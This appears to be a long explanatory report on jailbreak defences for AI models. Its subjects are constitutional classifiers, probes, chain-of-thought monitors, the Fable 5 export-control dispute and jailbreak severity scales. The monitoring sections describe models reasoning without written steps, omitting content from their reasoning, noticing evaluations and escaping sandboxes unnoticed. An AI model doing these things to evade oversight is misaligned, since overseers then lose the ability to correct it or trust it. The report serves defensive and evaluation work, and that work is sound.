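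A classifier is usually also a language model reading text that an attacker wrote, and it makes mistakes too. The more its mistakes overlap with the main model's, the less protection it adds. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against the main model and the classifier misses 5%. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attacks get through, but if every attack the classifier misses also succeeds against the main model, 5% do.

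### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic developed for this purpose. It starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and allow. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals but permits explanations of household ones. Without the permitted categories, a classifier might learn to block chemistry in general. Anthropic uses these rules to train a separate model, whereas the principles in Constitutional AI are used to train the chat model.

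The researchers then turn the rules into training examples. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and adding known jailbreaks, and a further model generates new attacks. The researchers also add a large set of harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than customers. When a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

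With this data, the researchers train two classifiers. One reads the prompt. The other scores the answer while the main model is still writing it, so the user doesn't have to wait for a complete answer to pass inspection. After each token t, the output classifier estimates

$$p_t = P(\text{full answer is harmful} \mid \text{first } t \text{ tokens})$$

and the service stops the answer as soon as this probability exceeds a threshold. If the scores run 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.40 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer stops at the third token, even though the fourth would have passed. The service can't take back text that a user has already seen, so the classifier has to become suspicious early without reacting to every alarming word.

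### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

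None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers, so even the partial successes probably overstate how much useful information the attackers obtained. But the payment rules could also have made the prototype look stronger than it was, because participants were paid for answers with half the full detail and had little reason to go further. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

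Partial success matters less when a dangerous project has many steps. If an attacker needs a detailed answer at each of N steps and gets one with probability q each time, the chance of completing them all is

$$q^N$$

If q is 0.6, roughly the best participant's record, and there are ten steps, that is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present a fuller version, which also gives credit for partial answers, as an illustration. Both versions assume that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, because an attack that works on one step will probably work on the rest.

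The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For a second version, the researchers expanded the permitted categories, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on software-generated jailbreaks, including 5,681 of kinds that they had kept out of training. The attack success rate fell from 86% with the model's own training alone to under 5% with the classifiers. The 86% figure is so high partly because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training. The participants who had attacked the prototype did not attack this version directly.

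The second version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues separately replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The participants had written these prompts to get past classifiers, often by softening their questions, which helps explain why safety training made so little difference.

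### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

Very few requests to a commercial service are attempts to build a weapon. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. In a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 1,000 innocent ones. Only 9% of the requests it blocks would be harmful, even though it classifies more than 99.8% of all requests correctly.

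If h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{h\,d}{h\,d + (1-h)\,f}$$

When attacks are this rare, most of the possible improvement comes from lowering f. Raising d to 100% would catch one more harmful request and leave the number of false alarms unchanged. Cutting f to 0.01% would reduce the number of innocent users blocked to about 100, and half of the alarms would then be correct.

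By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's prototype, with its 44% refusal rate, would have refused 440,000 of the million requests, far too many to be usable. The second version would have refused an extra 0.38%, or 3,800 requests, which is still far more than the 100 attacks.

Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what the classifier blocks. A developer might accept them to stop 99 attempts to make a biological weapon, but not to stop 99 requests for rude jokes. Some users also get more false alarms than others. A chemist may trigger a chemical weapons classifier every week, while someone who asks for recipes may never trigger it.

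Rerouting flagged questions to an older model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2, makes each false alarm less disruptive, so the company can use a more sensitive classifier. But if an attacker can jailbreak the older model too, rerouting only reduces the quality of the harmful answer. Rerouting therefore works best when the older model refuses reliably or lacks the dangerous ability.

### Reading the whole exchange for less

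Anthropic first used one classifier that read only the prompt and another that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some harmful exchanges look innocent when a classifier reads either half alone. The disguises that hid the harm also made the main model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. But the gap between those two results suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

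The Anthropic team's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as it appears together with the prompt that led to it. This increased the computing cost of the safeguards by half. To bring the cost down, the team put a cheaper classifier in front. The cheap one reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the expensive one, which makes the decision. If the first costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges goes on to the second, the average cost is

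$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that total.

The team therefore replaced the first stage with a probe, which reads the main model's activations and takes almost no compute to run. The resulting system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or 55,000 exchanges in the example of a million requests. If these include nearly all of the 100 harmful requests, about one in 550 exchanges at the second stage is an attack, compared with one in 10,000 across all traffic. The second stage's alarms are then much more likely to be correct.

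Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each system to get it to answer eight target questions. They called an attack a high-risk flaw if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk flaws found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
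| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions at half the full detail. Four attacks had succeeded at this against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme succeeded against the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Their success is a reason not to treat the lack of such an attack on the final system as proof that no universal jailbreak exists.

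The numbers of flaws are also small. At the rate found in the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. This comparison is also imperfect, because the systems protected different Claude models and the team changed the questions and payments.

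The reduction in cost is more certain, though the paper's headline figure of 40-fold compares the final system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. If those classifiers added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, as the second version did in 2025, the final system would add less than 1%.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, using a shadow deployment, in which a system runs alongside the live service without affecting it. The rate covers every exchange the system would have refused, including any it was right to refuse. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 requests in a million, so even if 99 of them were real attacks, about 400 harmless requests would be refused.

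OpenAI's monitor for biological risk also has two tiers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks only whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. The first tier can be simple because recognising a subject is easier than recognising an attack. But it also sends ordinary biology homework to the second tier, while a first tier trained to spot jailbreaks could let that homework through without a second check.

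### Probes as a defence

The probe in Anthropic's system is a weighted sum. For each token it multiplies the main model's activations h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The main model has already computed h to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model from Google would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

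Training such a probe is difficult because the training data labels whole conversations as harmful or harmless, and a harmful conversation usually begins innocently. If two conversations open with the same question about fertiliser, and one then turns to gardening and the other to explosives, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, because one of the two is labelled harmful. Anthropic's method gives most of the weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and still flag what follows. It also averages the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

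On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because their scores were more alike. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, so it makes sense to have a second stage check what it flags.

A probe may make different mistakes from a separate classifier because it uses the main model's activations instead of processing the text afresh. If so, it could help with the decode gap, in which the main model can decode a disguised request but the classifier can't. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A probe also inherits the main model's errors. Yang, Yu and colleagues suspect that some jailbreaks work by preventing the model from representing a request as harmful, in which case the signal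 the probe needs may be missing. A separate classifier is then the better safeguard because it doesn't use the main model's activations.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

Developers can also monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought, which often reveals an attack before the answer does, as Kimi K3's did in the 23-model test. In Mao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 had usually identified the risk before it gave a harmful answer. A monitor that read R1's reasoning could have blocked many of those answers, because it would only need to detect that R1 had identified a risk and could ignore R1's later justification for answering.

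OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. The tests covered several kinds of misbehaviour, so the result supports monitoring for misuse only indirectly. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. It also suggests that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power overall. Long reasoning can therefore help an outside monitor, although it can also weaken a model's refusal, as in Zhao and colleagues' attack.

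Meta may already use such a monitor to block misuse. In the 23-model test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 blocked 114 of the 179 attack requests (64%) with reasoning off and all 179 with reasoning on. The researcher inferred that Meta monitors the chain of thought. The inference is reasonable, but the researcher could see only that the replies came back empty. Meta might instead apply stricter filters when reasoning is on, which would produce the same numbers. The test also included no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguard would block honest users.

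### Whether models can control what their reasoning shows

A chain-of-thought monitor relies on the text it reads, so it may find nothing if a model can leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning or do without written reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word or write only in lower case. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to do so.

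The failure to follow such instructions is specific to the reasoning. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a summary of the same study by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its answers. The abstract of the conference version gives 5% for the reasoning.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and models had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its control slightly. OpenAI called the overall result reassuring but acknowledged that following an instruction about wording is only a proxy for whether a model with a reason to hide something could do so. An attacker attempting a jailbreak could tell even a model without hidden aims what to leave out, but the study suggests that such instructions would usually have failed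 at the time.

By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had warned that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

The biggest change was in models' ability to reason without writing out their steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had previously tested got beyond problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to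 sustain this over tens of thousands of words. This finding covers only explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do it unprompted.

Another AISI experiment shows that a monitor can miss escape attempts when it sees a model's actions but not its reasoning. Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

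These results matter more for agents than for chat. Someone who jailbreaks a chat model wants a harmful answer, which an output classifier can check however little the model reasoned. An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look ordinary, and its reasoning may be the clearest evidence of their purpose.

A clean chain of thought in a test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that is aware of monitoring may behave differently when it believes nobody is watching. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

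### Why monitoring is getting harder

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November by Wang and colleagues at the company, traces both trends to ordinary ways of improving models. Unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

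Here N is the number of tokens in a text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable in general, so they are unlikely to stop for the sake of monitoring.

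draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence for the same link and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has. The evidence is a strong correlation between models, and other things change along with perplexity. One of them is architecture, which OpenAI also names as a cause. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes each token.

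OpenAI attributes the growth in control to reinforcement learning and to training on text that models wrote. This seems to conflict with its March study, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small model's control by more than a factor of ten. Both results could hold if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for shaping its reasoning, while other kinds of training might teach it to follow instructions everywhere, including in its chain of thought. Chen and colleagues similarly suspect that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had unusually high control because its training put pressure on the chain of thought itself.

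OpenAI calls unwritten reasoning and control imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out every step. But direct measurements also suggest that monitoring is getting harder. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning. 凤凰网 adds that Google DeepMind made a similar admission about Gemini 4 Argon.

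*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families and found that monitoring can fail even on tasks too difficult for the models to solve without writing out their reasoning. A chain of thought can evidently help a model reach an answer without containing the information a monitor needs.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that encourages a model's reasoning to retain as much information as possible about its output. This largely restored monitoring in models whose reasoning had become less informative because of other training. In models without this problem, it helped both chain-of-thought monitors and activation probes predict how the model would behave on three safety benchmarks. The method departs from OpenAI's policy of not putting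 training pressure on the chain of thought. The researchers designed the training to avoid giving models more selective control over their reasoning, but a developer would have to check that it avoids this in a much larger model before relying on it.

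## How developers test, disclose and patch

Some attacks get past every classifier and monitor, so developers must keep finding and fixing weaknesses. Usually, someone discovers an attack and reports it privately. The developer reproduces it, judges how serious it is and updates a classifier to block it. A deeper fix has to wait for further training, often of the next model. The developer can then rerun the attack against every later version, a practice called regression testing.

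OpenAI took most of these steps before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, when it fixed the gap in biology refusals that SecureBio had reported. Customers did not have the model yet, so none lost access. Repairs are harder after release, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

### Who looks for weaknesses

Developers red-team each model by having their own staff attack it, and they also bring in outsiders. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes bug bounties that pay researchers for reporting flaws, and pre-release tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials. A bounty is unlikely to attract someone like Trim, who can sell a jailbreak to criminals instead.

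Bounties influence what people report. Anthropic's earlier programme offered substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks, which gave researchers little reason to report an attack that worked on only one kind of request. At the end of June 2026, the company added a programme on the reporting platform HackerOne for any potential cybersecurity jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. It also began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

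Experts with enough time usually find a jailbreak. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on only a narrow range of requests, but CNAS doesn't say which requests it worked on.

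Some jailbreak reports are mistaken or disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable shortly after its launch, which Anthropic denied. To settle such a claim, a developer has to reproduce the attack, then check whether the model would have given the same answer without it and whether the safeguards were supposed to block that answer.

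### What system cards report

Much of what the public knows about developers' own tests comes from system cards. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 covers dangerous capabilities, refusals, prompt injection against agents, and how well the model can control its chain of thought. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's results from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos on research problems. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

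These results indicate how much an attacker could gain from a jailbreak. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached its next biology threshold, but wants to know what result would have met it. Without that information, outsiders can see that the model improved but can't tell how close it came to requiring stronger protection.

OpenAI's reports include more information about resistance to attack, such as GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreaks and the later decline in GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can't compare these results with Anthropic's, however.

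Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported automated safety test results only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI criticises this practice across the industry because a comparison with the previous model shows whether safeguards improved but not whether they are good enough. For example, if a model's rate of harmful answers falls by a tenth, it could have gone from 1% to 0.9% or from 50% to 45%.

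The policies behind the cards can be just as vague. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that assesses AI companies, found that Anthropic's standard for protecting its more dangerous models required red-teaming and rapid repairs but set out no measurable procedures for either. OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards. A company can meet such a policy without making clear to readers what result would have counted as a failure.

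### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, because officials had heard that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. CNAS writes that several other companies had also done so, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The department used export controls, which the government had never before applied to an AI model. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, so Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

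The government had a serious reason to worry. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable but with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If someone could remove Fable's safeguards, any subscriber might have had that ability. The administration also trusted its source, which it called a "highly credible trusted partner".

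Anthropic first described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak for which it had received only "verbal evidence". It then spent about two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

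Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, thought the report described no real bypass. Anthropic had shown it to her privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code containing flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Fable declined to review this code for security problems but still helped find and fix the flaws and test the fixes. Moussouris considered this the everyday work of defending software. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she called it "the model working as intended". The article also reports that she said Anthropic was not paying her.

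Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support shows how much defenders valued the model, but it is weak evidence about the jailbreak because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read the report.

### Repair or attack?

The two accounts differ on the most sensitive part of the report. Anthropic refers to a demonstration of an exploit, while Moussouris refers to scripts that test whether a repair works. They may be describing the same code, because a test of repaired software often has to attempt the original attack. The same script would fail against the repaired program and succeed against an unrepaired copy, so a classifier can't distinguish the two purposes from the script alone.

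Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities. Its comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the flaws in the report's code were public or planted, and weaker models could find them, which suggests the test was easy. The comparison doesn't show what the technique would have produced on code whose flaws only a model as capable as Mythos could find. To rule out the government's worry, someone would have to try the technique on harder targets and publish at least the success rate.

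The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed "to proactively detect and address security risks" in the models. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

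Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that both the old and new ones were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment of the old safeguards makes it harder to argue that the original flaw justified closing the service. The episode also affected OpenAI. ARI, an AI policy group, notes that the administration asked the company in June to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

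### Blocking a technique and fixing a class

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company expects the few answers that get through to contain too little detail to help an attacker. This is a good result for two weeks' work, but the figure doesn't measure how often other ways of getting the same help would succeed.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because companies block the ones that circulate widely, so they rewrote each attack to exploit the same underlying weakness. Their collection of 67 techniques allows more than 100 million valid combinations. A filter that recognises one exact combination would miss practically all of the others. The collection includes 23 basic strategies, so a defence that completely defeated one of them would remove very roughly 4% of the combinations.

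Developers can avoid responding to each attack separately by judging what an answer would allow someone to do. An output classifier that recognises instructions for making a nerve agent can block them however the user phrased the request. This works well when few honest users need the blocked material, but much less well for software flaws, because attackers and defenders want the same information. Moussouris therefore argues that no one can remove the disputed ability without making the model worse at repairing code.

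In a later description of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, offer attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers aim to block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of some professionals' jobs, but Fable's classifiers block them until Anthropic has better ways to verify users.
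- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other widely available tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, should get through, and any blocks are probably errors.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk help. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic says the Amazon technique falls within this margin.

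On this account, the margin worked as Anthropic intended, because the first successful attack unlocked nothing very dangerous. But a larger margin also includes more behaviour that someone can unlock and report as a jailbreak. Officials who hear that a user got past the safeguards may not know whether the user got help with ransomware or with routine debugging.

By September, Anthropic had loosened its restrictions. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its safeguards target the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's but allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic had already allowed this in Claude Opus 5. The company had blocked the disputed technique within weeks, then permitted much of the same kind of work in the next version. That supports Moussouris's view that the work was largely defensive, although better classifiers may also have made it safer to allow.

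### What the new filter cost

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish the size of the increase. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Moussouris objects in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this left defenders with a weaker model for everyday work. She adds that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos, so those that most needed help would be worse protected. Attackers could keep using other models.

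Even a small false alarm rate can disrupt an agent's work, because one task may involve many exchanges with the model. If a classifier wrongly flags a share f of harmless exchanges and a task needs n of them, the chance of at least one interruption is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If the false-alarm rate f is 0.5% per exchange, a task of ten exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task of 100 exchanges has about a 39% chance. False alarms are therefore most likely in long, difficult tasks, which are the main reason to pay for the strongest model.

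This may explain why some users thought Fable had become less capable after its return. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside testing company found the model unchanged, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo writes that users weren't told, although Anthropic had said it would notify them.

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 provided a cleaner measurement, because the two products share a model and differences in ability can't explain a gap between their scores. In results published by Anthropic, Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. According to paddo, cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

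paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 worked on the fallback model that received the rerouted requests. A repair to the main model may therefore leave the fallback open.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

When the government acted in June, it had no agreed way to rate the Amazon finding. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

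Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- On how many different offensive tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker obtain it?

If assessors find on the first question that the attacker gains nothing, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets the level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if a fix is unlikely soon.

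Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else would have helped an attacker greatly, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner can detect it. SecurityBrief UK notes this shifting baseline, which means that the same behaviour by the same model can receive different scores at different times.

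The rule makes sense for estimating the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it can excuse every company at once. Suppose five companies' models all give the same dangerous help when jailbroken. Each jailbreak scores zero because attackers could use the other four models, so no company has to repair its own. The scale also favours Anthropic in its own dispute, because the company found that other models could match everything in the Amazon report, which would probably make the finding CJS-0. Anthropic blocked the technique anyway, so the score would not have predicted its response.

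Because of the question about availability, a secret jailbreak scores lower than a published one, even if both unlock the same abilities. The lower score reflects the danger on the day of the assessment, but the jailbreak can leak overnight, and a developer who had put off the repair would then have to hurry.

CNAS proposed its own scheme on 26 June, before Anthropic published its draft. Like Anthropic's, its criteria include how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked help is and how many people can reproduce it. They also include whether the attack works only in a single exchange or also over long tasks by an agent, which Anthropic's scale doesn't score separately. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the attack on several companies' models and rate it before the government responds. The company whose product is at stake would then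 not rate the jailbreak itself, but the agencies would need enough skilled staff to work quickly.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic could suspend Fable, change a classifier and move every customer to the repaired service the next day. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies people have already downloaded.

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on all of them and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. *Security Stress Test* adds that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

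DeepSeek missed at least two chances to prevent this failure, so open weights don't explain it. The jailbreak was public before DeepSeek released V4-Pro, so a regression test with known attacks could have exposed the weakness while there was still time for more training. FAR.AI also ran its tests through DeepSeek's official paid interface, where DeepSeek could have added a filter without changing the model. Open weights do make the consequences permanent, so most of the useful testing of open-weight models has to happen before release.

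### A common minimum

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, requires all leading models to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that nobody can reliably use any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks to get practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues based the standard on defences that several companies already use and have described publicly. They recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activations, adding independent input and output filters, and testing combinations of attacks. They also suggest turning each newly discovered jailbreak into a reusable test, which would have helped DeepSeek.

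Unlike Anthropic's severity scale, the standard doesn't let a company excuse a weakness by showing that a competitor has the same one. FAR.AI reasons that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest leading model.

Meeting the standard proves little on its own. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, and the headline count would omit an attack that worked on 70% of requests, just short of FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak. All the scored requests are harmful, so a buyer would need a separate test for false refusals.

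Failing the standard is more informative, because a model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard for models they buy. Developers would still need time to comply. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

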